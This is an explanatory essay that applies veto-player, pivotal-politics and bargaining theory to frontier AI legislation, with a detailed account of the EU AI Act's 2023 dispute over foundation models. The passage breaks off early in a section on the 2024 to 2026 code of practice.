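# Why laws on frontier AI take so long when many bodies must agree

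## How the number of decision-makers and their voting rules affect lawmaking

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Rules on frontier AI require the companies that develop these models to test them for dangerous abilities before release, publish and follow a safety plan, guard the models against theft, or report serious incidents to a regulator. Because the most capable models keep changing, lawmakers often define frontier models by the computing power used to train them. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

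AI companies can make voluntary commitments, but imposing a duty backed by penalties normally requires a statute, and few constitutions let one body enact a statute alone. A US federal law needs the approval of the House of Representatives and the Senate and the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. An EU law normally begins with a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive, and then needs the approval of both the elected European Parliament and the Council of the EU, made up of ministers from the 27 member governments. A treaty needs the consent of every state it would bind.

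People use the word "delay" for at least four problems. The bodies may agree, but slowly. They may fail to agree, so nothing changes. They may agree on something weaker than most of them wanted. Or they may pass the law promptly but have its duties start years later.

Brady and Volden's *Revolving Gridlock* uses the American minimum wage to explain how Congress gets stuck. In 1977 Congress raised the wage from $2.30 to $3.35 an hour, but in steps over four years, so part of the law took effect long after the vote. Congress then made no change until 1989, while inflation reduced what $3.35 could buy. In 1988 George Bush's presidential campaign expected that if he opposed an increase, Democrats would weaken the bill until it had enough votes to override his veto. A late start date, a deadlock and a weakened bill have different causes, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

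Delay is structural when it results from the number of bodies that must agree and their voting rules, so it would recur with different people and different bills. Two theories from political science best explain how this might happen.

### Veto players

Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, uses a single concept, the veto player, to compare countries across the usual categories (presidential or parliamentary, one chamber or two). A veto player is a person or body that must agree before a policy can change. If the veto players cannot agree, the status quo stays in force, whether that is an old rule or no rule at all. The status quo's winset is the set of proposals that all the veto players prefer to it.

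Tsebelis measures how open a system is to change by the size of its winset, the set of laws that enough decision-makers would accept in place of current policy. A large winset contains many options, including some far from current policy, while a small one allows only small changes, which may not be worth pursuing if negotiating takes any effort.

Adding a veto player never enlarges the winset, the set of changes that every veto player would accept. When a fourth player joins three others, any change that all four accept is one the original three would also accept. As two players move apart along the same line, the set of changes both would accept shrinks or stays the same.

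The third factor is how divided the members of a chamber or party are. Tsebelis shows that under simple majority rule, a divided body is easier to satisfy than a united one, because a proposer can assemble a majority from different members for different proposals. The geometry relies on the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every line splitting the members in half. If the yolk has radius *r* and the status quo lies at distance *d* from its centre, everything the body could accept lies within *d* + 2*r* of that centre. When *d* = 5, this limit is 5 for a single person, for whom *r* is zero, and 6 for a body with *r* = 0.5.

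Counting veto players takes care because they can be institutions or parties. In the United States, they are the House, the Senate and the president, as set out in the constitution. In a coalition government, they are the parties whose support the government needs. In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis (2002) counts only one in the United Kingdom, although bills there pass through two houses, because a single disciplined party usually controls the outcome.

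An additional veto player, meaning a person or body whose agreement is required, does not always make policy harder to change. Under the absorption rule that Tsebelis (2000) sets out in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, a new veto player has no effect if its position lies between those of existing ones. A French president from the parliamentary majority is absorbed in this way, but François Mitterrand was not when he faced a right-wing majority. He refused to sign the government's ordinances, so it had to take the same measures through Parliament as ordinary laws. Counting the bodies in a procedure therefore overstates the difficulty of passing a law whenever some of them want much the same thing.

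### Voting thresholds

Each body has its own rule for approving a proposal. A simple majority is more than half of the votes cast. A supermajority is a larger share, such as three-fifths or two-thirds. Unanimity requires that no member vote against. Under consensus, which is common in international bodies, there is no vote. The chair declares a text adopted if nobody formally objects, so a single member can block it, but a member who only has doubts can stay silent and let it pass.

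The Council of the EU decides most legislation by qualified majority, which requires the support of at least 55% of member states representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A blocking minority, the group needed to prevent such a majority, normally requires at least four states with more than 35% of the population. Germany, France and Italy together hold about 47% of the population but would still need a fourth state to block a law.

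A bill needs only a simple majority to pass the US Senate, but senators can prolong debate indefinitely, a tactic known as the filibuster. Ending debate on most bills requires 60 of the 100 senators to vote for cloture, though some budget bills are exempt. According to Brady and Volden, 53 senators voted in September 1988 to end debate on a minimum wage increase. This was a majority but seven votes short of cloture, and the bill did not pass that year.

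| Decision | Needed to pass | Enough to block |
|---|---|---|
| Council of the EU, qualified majority | 15 of 27 states with 65% of the population | Four states with over 35% of the population, or any 13 states |
| European Parliament, first reading | More than half of votes cast | Half of votes cast |
| US House, ordinary bill | More than half of votes cast | Half of votes cast |
| US Senate, cloture | 60 of 100 senators | 41 senators |
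| US Senate, overriding a veto | Two-thirds of those voting, 67 if all vote | 34 senators if all vote |

Absences can make laws harder to pass. Tsebelis points out that when a voting rule counts all members and not just those voting, a missing member has the same effect as a no vote. If a share *a* of members is absent, an absolute majority requires a fraction (1/2)/(1 − *a*) of those who vote. That means two-thirds of them if a quarter of members are absent, and all of them if half are. The European Parliament needs an absolute majority to amend a law at second reading, and its leaders used to schedule floor votes for Wednesdays partly for that reason.

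A higher voting threshold shrinks the winset, the set of proposals that could defeat the status quo, and can empty it. Division within a chamber makes change easier under simple majority rule, because a proposer has more possible coalitions, but harder under a supermajority rule. The decisive vote then belongs to a member further from the centre, and that distance grows as members disagree more. It is therefore harder to pass a law in a polarised Senate that needs 60 votes than in a polarised chamber that needs 51.

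Tsebelis uses the EU as his real-life example. Under an understanding called the Luxembourg compromise, the Council normally required unanimity, which gave every government a veto. The Single European Act of 1987 brought qualified majority voting into use, hundreds of laws followed, and the single market was complete within five years. This sequence fits the theory well, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because governments adopted the new voting rule in order to build the single market and so had largely decided to legislate before they changed it.

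### A worked example

Suppose a single scale from 0 to 10 measures how strict a frontier AI law is, with 0 meaning no law. Three bodies must decide. Their ideal laws lie at 8, 5 and 2, and each body prefers whichever option is closer to its ideal. There is no law now, so the status quo is 0.

Each body will accept anything up to twice its ideal, because beyond that point the proposal is further from its ideal than 0 is. At exactly twice its ideal, a body is indifferent, which counts here as a yes. The body at 2 accepts laws up to 4, the body at 5 accepts laws up to 10, and the body at 8 accepts everything on the scale. If all three must agree, the winset runs from 0 to 4. If any two are enough, the bodies at 5 and 8 can pass anything up to 10.

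If a fourth body with an ideal of 6 also has a veto, the winset under unanimity still ends at 4, because that body accepts everything on the scale. This is an example of the absorption rule. A fourth body with an ideal of 1 would have cut the limit to 2.

The outcome changes if a modest law is already in force, with the status quo at 3. The body at 2 now thinks the existing law is too strict and accepts only laws between 1 and 3. The body at 5 accepts laws between 3 and 7, and the body at 8 accepts anything from 3 upwards. The three ranges share only the point 3, so under unanimity the law cannot change. A two-of-three majority can still move it up to 7.

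| Who must agree | Possible laws, status quo 0 | Possible laws, status quo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| All of 8, 5 and 2 | Up to 4 | No change |
| All of 8, 6, 5 and 2 | Up to 4 | No change |
| Any two of 8, 5 and 2 | Up to 10 | Above 3, up to 7 |

Under unanimity, passing a weak law with the aim of tightening it later can block a stronger law that was possible at the outset. Starting from no law, at 0, all three bodies could have agreed on 3.5. Once they have settled on 3, they cannot move to 3.5, because the most reluctant body now compares the proposal with the existing law.

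The example also shows why it matters who drafts the law. With no law in force and unanimity required, a drafter at 8 who can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer will propose 4, the strictest law the reluctant body will tolerate. A drafter at 2 will propose 2. Tsebelis calls the drafter the agenda setter, who chooses which law within the winset to propose.

### Pivotal members

Keith Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* reaches a similar conclusion about a single legislature by asking whose vote decides whether a bill clears each hurdle. It argues that in the US Congress this is usually the senator whose vote ends a filibuster or the legislator whose vote overrides a veto, and seldom the member who supplies a bare majority.

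In *Introduction to the American Political Process*, Magazinnik describes the model's fixed order of moves. The median legislator, with half the chamber on either side, first proposes a bill or leaves things as they are. The filibuster pivot then decides whether debate ends, the president signs or vetoes the bill, and Congress may override a veto.

If senators are ranked from left to right and the president is conservative, an existing policy anywhere between the 41st and the 67th senator stays in place, because 41 senators will filibuster any move to the right and 34 will sustain the veto of any move to the left. Under a liberal president, this range runs from the 34th senator to the 60th. Brady and Volden call it the gridlock region. Because it exists whichever party holds the White House, Krehbiel (1996) claims in *Institutional and Partisan Sources of Gridlock* that gridlock arises under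 both unified and divided government.

The effect of a 60-vote rule on a bill depends on where the status quo lies. *Correcting Douthat on the filibuster* (Nyhan, 2010) reproduces a note from Krehbiel that separates three cases. To illustrate them on the strictness scale, suppose the median senator wants a law at 6 and the filibuster pivot wants one at 4.

If present law stands at 5, between the pivot and the median senator, the pivot blocks any tightening and the law stays as it is. If it stands at 3, the pivot will accept anything up to 5, so the median senator gets a stricter law, but not one at 6. If it stands at 1, the pivot will accept anything up to 7, so the median senator gets 6, as they would without the filibuster.

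In this model, the Senate's 60-vote rule alone does not explain the absence of a federal frontier AI law. Having no rule at all is an extreme status quo, and a supermajority requirement protects extreme status quos least. A pivotal senator at 4 would accept any law up to 8. Even one at 1 would accept a law at 2, so the model predicts a weak law in that case rather than none. For the 60-vote rule to explain the absence of any law, the pivotal senator must want no law at all, or the bill must include something else that the senator dislikes. Preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, is an obvious candidate.

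That second possibility fits the model poorly because it needs a second scale, and Krehbiel assumes that all positions lie on one line. He also leaves out party discipline and interest groups, and Magazinnik lists all three assumptions among those that might break the theory. The single line is a serious simplification for AI bills, which mix safety with copyright, industrial competition and the powers of states. The model is still a useful check, because anyone who says that a threshold killed a bill should be able to name the pivotal member and say what that member preferred to the bill.

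### Why vetoes explain blockage better than lost time

Neither theory predicts how long lawmaking takes. If the winset is empty, no law can pass until someone's position or the status quo changes. If it is not empty, nothing in the model stops the players from adopting a new law immediately, though Tsebelis notes that they may still not adopt one. He also rejected the claim of an earlier theorist, William Riker, that two chambers delay choices until they reach agreement. In Tsebelis's view, two chambers leave a range of outcomes open.

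However, a blocked legislature can look like a slow one in hindsight. The US minimum wage stayed the same for years because it lay inside the gridlock region. Inflation then reduced its real value so much that even reluctant members preferred an increase, and Congress passed one in 1989. For most of that time no agreement was available, but someone who measured only the interval between the two laws would conclude that Congress was slow. The same could happen with AI if more capable models or a serious accident made a reluctant body want stricter rules. In the worked example, moving the most reluctant body's ideal from 2 to 4 raises the limit under unanimity from 4 to 8.

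It is harder to explain why bodies lose time when an agreement does exist, because in the standard model of bargaining they lose none. In Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982), two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie of size 1, and refusing an offer means waiting a round. Suppose that a pie next round is worth only a fraction δ of a pie now, and call the proposer's share *x*. A player who refuses becomes the next proposer and gets *x* a round later, which is worth δ*x* now. The first proposer therefore offers exactly δ*x* and keeps the rest, so *x* = 1 − δ*x*, which gives *x* = 1/(1 + δ). With δ at 0.9, the first proposer gets about 53% of the pie, and the players settle in the first round.

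Patience matters a great deal in this model. Rubinstein proved that, in a version where each round costs the players a fixed sum, the player with the lower cost takes the whole pie if they make the first offer. Both players can work out how a long negotiation would end, so they agree to those terms at once.

Real negotiators do wait, and Wolitzky's (2024) *Lecture 12*, a set of slides for graduate students at MIT, surveys the reasons. The leading one is incomplete information. A negotiator who does not know the least the other side would accept may offer too little. The other side may also refuse an acceptable offer in the hope of a better one. Words alone are unconvincing in this situation, so negotiators use delay to prove their resolve. Peter Cramton's *Strategic Delay in Bargaining* gives the example of a seller who says her house is worth a great deal to her. Anyone could say that, but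 only a seller with little to lose from waiting will let months go by, so the waiting makes her claim believable.

But uncertainty alone does not always cause long delays. Theorists have shown that when only one side has a secret and offers can follow each other quickly, the parties settle almost immediately under fairly general conditions, a result known as the Coase conjecture. Both sides know that the uninformed side would soon soften its terms, so it offers the softer terms at the start.

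Lawmaking can become a contest of stubbornness, which economists call a war of attrition. Two sides want the same prize, each month of fighting harms both, and the first to give in loses the prize. If the prize is worth twelve months of that harm to each side, then in the solution where both use the same strategy, each has a one-in-twelve chance per month of giving in, and the fight lasts six months on average. A parliament and a council that have each staked their reputation on one clause are in roughly this position.

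Parties may also wait if they expect to learn something soon that bears on the value of the deal. This seems especially likely with frontier AI. A government unsure whether a computing threshold will cover the right models may prefer to see the next generation first, and by then another is on its way. Deadlines can discourage waiting. In several of the models that Wolitzky surveys, the chance of agreement jumps as the deadline arrives. An interview in the Niskanen Center's *Are divided governments the cause of delays and shutdowns* reports a similar pattern in American state budgets, where divided government did not make late budgets more likely in states whose government shuts down if the budget is late. Most AI bills face no such penalty for delay.

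The evidence for the information theory comes mainly from labour disputes. As the theory implies, strikes over union contracts are more frequent and longer where the parties have more private information. Yet negotiators compromise more often than the war of attrition predicts, and people in laboratory experiments do not closely follow the equilibrium strategies. The theory is better at explaining what lengthens a negotiation than at predicting how many months it will take.

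The last cause of delay is that some stages cannot begin until others have finished, which slows lawmaking even when nobody is acting strategically. For example, a committee reports before the chamber votes, and a regulator writes detailed rules after the law exists. Even if everyone agrees from the first day, five stages of two months each take ten months in sequence, but they would take only two months if they could all run at the same time.

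Here having more bodies lengthens the process directly, which makes this the clearest case of structural delay in the strict sense. Delay depends less directly on the number of bodies when it comes from bluffing or waiting for news. An extra veto player adds one more set of intentions to guess at, but it may add almost no time if its intentions are well known.

### Informal negotiation before the formal votes

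Lawmakers usually negotiate an acceptable text in private and then vote, rather than voting on one proposal after another until something passes. In the EU, this usually happens in a trilogue, an informal negotiation in which a few representatives each from the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission try to settle on one text. Parliament and the Council then vote on the result. In Washington, party leaders, committee chairs and White House staff negotiate the text, sometimes in a conference committee of both chambers.

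In the model, the negotiators in these meetings are searching for a point inside the winset. Meeting can save a good deal of time, because negotiators in one room can learn within hours which clauses the other side will give up, while formal procedure would send a text back and forth between the institutions, with a vote at each turn. They can also trade, conceding on one subject to gain on another, which is difficult when each chamber votes on its own amendments. Because the finished text usually comes back as a package, it resembles the take-it-or-leave-it offer in the worked example, and the negotiators hold much of the agenda setter's power.

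Private talks between institutions can also slow lawmaking. Negotiators must first obtain a mandate from their own institution, and if the talks move outside it, they must get a new one before continuing. They also still have an incentive to bluff in private. A negotiator who claims that the ministers at home will never accept a clause may be telling the truth or holding out for a concession. Mandates can also change during the talks. In November 2023, in the sixth month of trilogues on the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy came out against binding rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which other AI products run.

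## The European Union's AI Act and the dispute over foundation models, 2021 to 2024

France, Germany and Italy raised their objection more than two and a half years after the Commission proposed the AI Act and less than a month before negotiators agreed on it. The objection barely delayed the Act and changed its content less than people feared at the time, although for a few weeks it seemed that it might prevent the law from passing at all.

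### Where the 39 months went

The Commission adopted its proposal on 21 April 2021. The Council then agreed its negotiating position unanimously on 6 December 2022, and Parliament voted on its position on 14 June 2023. These dates come from a note Spain wrote while it held the Council presidency, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The presidency passes to a different government every six months, and its holder chairs the Council's meetings and negotiates with Parliament for the Council.

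The first trilogue began straight after that vote. Negotiators met again in July and twice in October. A fifth trilogue opened on 6 December and produced a political agreement late on 8 December. Parliament approved the final text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The Council adopted it on 21 May, and the Act entered into force on 1 August. Its rules on general-purpose models began to apply a year later.

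| Stage | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Both institutions prepare positions, until the Council finishes | 21 April 2021 to 6 December 2022 | 19.5 |
| Parliament finishes its position | 6 December 2022 to 14 June 2023 | 6.2 |
| Trilogues | 14 June to 8 December 2023 | 5.8 |
| Checks on the text and final votes | 8 December 2023 to 21 May 2024 | 5.4 |
| Publication and entry into force | 21 May to 1 August 2024 | 2.4 |
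| Whole process (stages do not sum exactly because of rounding) | 21 April 2021 to 1 August 2024 | 39.4 |

Parliament and the Council began work at the same time. Parliament took nearly 26 months to reach its position, but only the last six lengthened the process, because the Council was still working on its own position until then. About two-thirds of the total time passed before the institutions could negotiate with each other, and those negotiations, called trilogues, took another 15%. Most of the early work was bargaining within each institution, among 27 governments in the Council and among committees and party groups in Parliament. A simple count of EU veto players does not include this internal bargaining.

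### How general-purpose models entered the text

The 2021 proposal sorted AI by use. It banned some uses and set strict requirements for high-risk ones and transparency rules for a few others. Companies that supplied the pre-trained models inside AI systems only had to cooperate with the makers of the finished product. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024), the Commission was thinking of models that did one narrow job, such as classifying images.

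Three successive Council presidencies then rewrote this part. In late 2021 Slovenia excluded general-purpose AI from the Act unless someone put it to a regulated use. In 2022 France extended some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that might be used for high-risk purposes. The Czech presidency kept that extension but left the details to a later Commission measure, because governments increasingly disagreed about them. A company could also avoid the requirements by forbidding high-risk uses in its own terms. The Council agreed unanimously in December 2022 partly because it had postponed the hardest question, how the requirements should apply to general-purpose AI.

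OpenAI had released ChatGPT a few days before that vote, and by January 2023 it had more than 100 million users. Parliament was still working on its position, and Kutterer argues that this slower pace gave Parliament time to take the new models into account. Parliament's June 2023 text was the first to use the term "foundation model". It required the makers of all such models to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy, to involve independent experts, and to document the risks they could not remove.

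The Act gained its first real duties for model makers during the six-month delay shown in the table. If Parliament had voted in December 2022, the trilogues would probably have started from two texts that regulated only uses. The delay therefore probably helped people who wanted strict rules for frontier models.

### The Spanish proposal for tiers

Compromise was difficult because the Council wanted duties that depended on how people used a system, while Parliament wanted duties for every foundation model, whatever its size. The Spanish presidency suggested three tiers in its note of 17 October 2023.

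Makers of every foundation model would have to document the model and its training, evaluate it by standard methods, and pass information to companies building on it. Makers of "very capable" models would also have to submit them to regular red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) by outside testers vetted by a new EU AI Office. These makers would also have to assess and reduce risks, including systemic ones, and undergo regular checks by independent auditors. A third tier would cover widely used general-purpose systems, with suggested thresholds of 10,000 business users or 45 million end users.

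The note proposed using computing power to identify very capable models. It gave no figure but suggested setting the threshold at the level that the best models of 2024 and 2025 would probably reach. A company whose model exceeded the threshold could argue that the model did not belong in the category, and the AI Office could in exceptional cases add a model that fell below it.

This seemed to work at the trilogue on 24 October. Kohn and van Neerven (2023) report in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* that Parliament gave up its plan for equal duties on all foundation models. Spain circulated a draft on 5 November. The remaining dispute was over who should define the top tier. The Council wanted the Commission to do it within 18 months of the Act's entry into force, while Parliament wanted the definition in the law itself.

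### The deadlock of November 2023

The agreement broke down inside the Council. On 9 November, at a meeting of its telecommunications working party, some governments spoke against any regulation of foundation models. The next day Parliament's team met the presidency for a technical session and walked out, reportedly two hours early. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) attributes the walkout to the presidency's lack of a clear negotiating mandate. Parliament had little to gain by staying, since the Council might not have kept any promise made in return for a concession.

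Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that when he left the room he would have put the Act's chances at 0% or 10%. By the following Wednesday, he again thought it had an even chance of passing before the European election.

On 18 November 2023, the governments of Italy, France and Germany set out their case in a non-paper, an informal document with no legal standing. *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* accepts the need for an AI Act but argues that it should regulate applications, because the risks lie there. It opposes "un-tested norms" for foundation models and any division into two tiers, and proposes "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for the time being. The only compulsory element would be a model card, which describes how a model works, what it can and cannot do,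 and how it performed in tests for bias and security. There would be no penalties at first, but the EU could add them after an observation period and a new impact assessment if breaches were repeated and went uncorrected.

The argument for regulating applications has some force when an employer uses a model to screen job candidates, since the use creates most of the risk. It is weaker for an ability, such as help with cyberattacks, that a model brings to every product built on it. Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on foundation models, objected on more practical grounds that model makers often have the bargaining power to dictate contract terms, so a law that puts every duty on downstream companies may burden those least able to meet it.

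Parliament reacted badly to the paper, which one official called "a declaration of war", according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023).

The Commission circulated a compromise on 19 November. It kept extra duties for models with systemic risk, which it would at first identify by computing power. But it took model cards from the three governments' paper and gave codes of practice a large role. It replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" and mentioned no penalties. Parliament's negotiators replied on 24 November. According to the law firm DLA Piper, they could accept codes of practice only as a supplement to transparency duties that applied to all models.

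The two sides met again on 27 November and made no progress. The presidency told Parliament that it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct, according to Agence Europe's *'AI Act', European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. Parliament's negotiators still wanted binding rules on cybersecurity, testing and environmental impact for models with systemic risk.

Yet the next day the presidency sent governments a draft that went well beyond codes. This second note, also entitled *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), would have required makers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. Following a code of practice was one way for a company to show that it complied. Spain may have seen no contradiction, since it expected most companies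 to comply through a code, but this also looks like the private bluffing described earlier.

The governments' ambassadors discussed the draft on 1 December. Table.Media reported that France held firm, while other countries, apparently including Germany and Italy, were more flexible.

The last trilogue opened at 3pm on Wednesday 6 December and broke off at 1pm the next day. In those 22 hours the negotiators settled the rules on models, according to Agence Europe. They came back at 9am on Friday, spent the day on banned uses and national security, and finished shortly before midnight.

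There is little reason to think the Act would have passed months earlier without the deadlock, although the dispute used up meetings that could have gone to other clauses. In a note of 17 October, before the three governments rebelled, Spain had already planned a trilogue for 6 December, and negotiators settled the model rules at that meeting. They missed the presidency's more ambitious goal of a deal by the end of November by about a week, and the talks ran over from Thursday to Friday mainly because of disagreement over law enforcement.

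### Three large states and a missing fourth

Eurostat put the EU's population at 448.4 million on 1 January 2023, so the 35% threshold for a blocking minority was 156.9 million people. Germany had 84.4 million people, France 68.1 million and Italy 58.9 million, for a total of 211.3 million.

The other 24 states held 53% of the population, below the 65% normally needed to pass a law. They could still have passed this one, because the EU treaties require at least four states to block a law. If one more state had withheld support, even Malta with its half a million people, the remaining 23 could not have passed it.

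| States withholding support | Population, millions | Share of EU | Can they block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Italy | 211.3 | 47% | No, only three states |
| Germany, France, Italy, Malta | 211.8 | 47% | Yes |
| Germany, France, Italy, Austria | 220.4 | 49% | Yes |
| France, Italy, Austria | 136.0 | 30% | No |

The threat worked without a fourth state declaring itself, because everyone could see how easy one would be to find. Mangin wrote in *'AI Act', co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models* that "several" governments, including those of France and Germany, opposed the tiers. A reluctant government could also abstain, which has the same effect as voting no under this rule. By 21 November, Table.Media expected no qualified majority for binding model rules.

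The presidency also needed the governments' backing long before any final vote, because it could not offer Parliament a concession without a mandate, and a deal that the ministers later rejected would have been worse than none. The Council had adopted its original position unanimously, so outvoting the three largest founding members on a flagship law would have broken sharply with that consensus.

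However, Parliament's negotiators could reasonably doubt that the three states would carry out their threat. The states could block the model rules only by blocking the whole Act, and they wanted an Act. They praised the Commission's proposal in their paper, and France was seeking wide exemptions for military and security uses in the same negotiation.

The votes needed to block the law mattered again in January 2024, when the final text went to the governments. France led efforts to change it, and IAPP named Austria, Germany and Italy as the other countries with reservations. Together, the four could have blocked the law. On 30 January Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing of the liberal FDP, dropped his objections, and Brussels Signal (2024) judged a blocking minority unlikely after that.

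Germany was the pivotal member because France, Italy and Austria needed another 21 million people to reach 35%, and apart from Germany only Spain or Poland could have supplied that many alone. Germany usually abstains in the Council when its governing parties disagree, so the pivotal decision lay with one party in its three-party coalition. This supports Tsebelis's point that veto players can be parties as well as institutions.

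On 2 February the ambassadors approved the text unanimously, although the Council had come close to having no majority. France still thought the computing threshold too low and the copyright rules too broad, according to Open Future's *Compromise text approved by the Member States* (2024), but it gave way on both. A vote against would have achieved little once a blocking minority was out of reach.

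### The part played by Mistral and Aleph Alpha

Most accounts trace the change of position to two start-ups, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Both built foundation models and feared that EU rules would hold them back as they tried to catch up with much richer American companies. Kohn and van Neerven write that the three governments changed position "under pressure from national AI companies". Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) gives the same explanation in angrier terms. This explanation fits the timing and the governments' language about European players. Neither account documents the exchanges between the companies and ministers, so it is unclear whether the companies changed the governments' minds or supplied arguments for a view they already held.

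Aleph Alpha's public position was milder than its government's. On 24 October it joined two other German companies and an industry association in signing the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023). The signatories rejected a test based on computing power, arguing that it would not measure risk, would need constant updating and would be easy to get round. They did not oppose tiers as such, and proposed that makers who published their models and risk documentation should have no further duties, while makers of closed models should face outside red-teaming, risk assessments and regular independent audits.

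Less than four weeks later, the German government rejected binding duties of this kind for any model. The companies' plan was self-interested, since it would have put the heaviest burden on closed developers such as OpenAI and Google. But it does show that at least one of the companies the governments were supposedly protecting would accept a demanding tier of rules for some models.

Other companies disagreed about what the law should require. Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) warned against overlapping tiers and asked negotiators to reject the tier for widely used systems. Stanford CRFM noted that an alliance of small and medium-sized European technology companies wanted requirements on foundation models. Small companies that build on another company's model benefit when that company has to document and test it.

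The voting rule helps explain why two young companies could have so much influence. A law needs a qualified majority to pass, so its opponents only have to win over a blocking minority. France and Germany together have 34% of the EU's population, so a company that persuades both governments is close to a blocking minority.

### Did the bargaining weaken the rules?

If the three governments had won, the Act would have required little more than a model card. The table compares their paper with Spain's October proposal and the Act as adopted.

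| | Tiered proposal, October 2023 | Three-state paper, November 2023 | Adopted Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for all models | Documentation, evaluation, information for companies downstream, copyright measures | Model card | Documentation, information for companies downstream, copyright policy, summary of training data |
| Extra duties for the most capable models | Outside red-teaming, risk assessment and mitigation, independent audits | None | Evaluation with adversarial testing, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity |
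| Test for the top tier | Computing power, no figure given | No top tier | Presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Widely used systems | A separate tier | No separate tier | No separate tier, but user numbers can count towards systemic risk |
| Enforcement | Corrective measures, up to suspension of a model | No penalties at first | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

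The adopted rules are much closer to Spain's proposal than to the three-state paper. Agence Europe concluded that Parliament's approach had prevailed on models. The rules keep the codes that the three governments wanted, but only as a way for companies to show that they meet duties already in the law. The first of these codes had not yet been written.

The provisions for independent scrutiny were weakened most. Spain had proposed regular red-teaming by vetted outsiders and regular independent audits. The Act requires adversarial testing but lets companies do it in-house, and it doesn't require routine audits, although the Commission can evaluate a model itself. The Act also dropped the separate tier for widely used systems. It is hard to say how much of this the three governments caused, because the October text was a sketch of possible compromises and Google, for one, was lobbying against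 the third tier before the deadlock began.

In other respects the rules became stricter during the dispute. The final text added incident reports and cybersecurity to the duties that Spain had listed for very capable models in October. It also set the computing threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the 10^26 in the presidency's draft of 28 November. This change determined whether the rules covered any model then in use. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the final threshold but well below the earlier one.

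Parliament's June text had required the makers of all foundation models to reduce risks. In October, before the three governments intervened, Parliament gave up that requirement to reach a deal with the Council on tiered rules. This ordinary compromise between two institutions reduced the number of models covered by more than the threat of a blocking minority did.

Parliament may also have made concessions elsewhere in exchange for the model rules. In the second half of the December session, the Council got most of what it wanted on security, including exceptions to the ban on live facial recognition by the police. Dragoș Tudorache, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, had said in November that models, law enforcement and governance had to be solved in parallel. This is consistent with a trade, though no participant's account in the press confirms one. If there was a trade, comparing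 only the model rules understates what Parliament gave up because of the objection.

### Did the coming election force an agreement?

Many people involved thought the European elections due in June 2024 left no room for failure. IAPP (2023) reported that without a deal, the Act would have been delayed by at least another year and returned to a new Parliament, new commissioners and a Council under Hungary's presidency. Tudorache called 6 December "the last date". The negotiators then met for 22 hours and settled the question they had failed to resolve for a month. This fits the deadline effect in bargaining models.

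The election left time for a deal after 6 December. Parliament's last session before the election was due to end on 25 April, and it approved the Act six weeks before that. Kohn and van Neerven put the real limit for a political agreement at around February. The nearer deadline was the end of Spain's presidency on 31 December, but Belgium would then have had a few weeks to finish the negotiations. Calling 6 December the last date was partly a forecast and partly a way to put pressure on the other side.

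A shared deadline is also a poor guide to who will give way. Parliament and the Commission mostly did not yield on foundation models, although they had staked more on the Act than the three governments had and might have been expected to give in under time pressure.

An election does not guarantee agreement either. Before the same election, the same Parliament and Council also had a proposal on civil liability for harm caused by AI, which Kutterer described as on hold in January 2024. The Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. The AI Act probably fared better because all three institutions wanted it, so the election deadline could speed up a deal they were already close to reaching.

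The election probably had its strongest effect after the December agreement. Until then, everyone who wanted a law risked running out of time. By January the text was finished, and any government that wanted changes had to reopen talks with Parliament with barely enough time to complete them. France spent that month asking for looser rules on the most powerful models, but a source told Agence Europe that the text had changed little by the time the ambassadors voted (*AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*).

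## The EU's code of practice, technical standards and postponed deadlines, 2024 to 2026

When the AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, much of the detail of what it required of companies had not been written. For example, it required the makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but did not specify which tests to run or how to judge the results. Legislators often leave such details for later because they lack the time or expertise to settle them, or because they could not otherwise agree on the law. Writing and approving the missing rules can then cause considerable delay after the final vote.

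The details also had to be ready by certain dates. The Act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), banned a few uses of AI from 2 February 2025 and applied its rules on general-purpose models from 2 August 2025. Most other duties were to start on 2 August 2026, and those for high-risk AI built into products such as lifts and medical devices a year later.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

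The code of practice describes how a company can meet the Act's duties on general-purpose models. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies. The European Commission expected the code by May 2025, nine months after the Act entered into force and three months before the duties began.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, ran the process. It appointed 13 independent experts to write the text and lead four working groups on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical measures against risk, and companies' internal governance. More than 1,400 participants from industry, universities, civil society and national governments could comment on the text, and they sent over 1,600 written submissions, according to the European Commission. The experts also drew on 40 workshops, some only for companies that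 make models.

| Version | Expected | Published |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Autumn 2024 | 14 November 2024 |
| Second draft | End of 2024 | 19 December 2024 |
| Third draft | Week of 17 February 2025 | 11 March 2025 |
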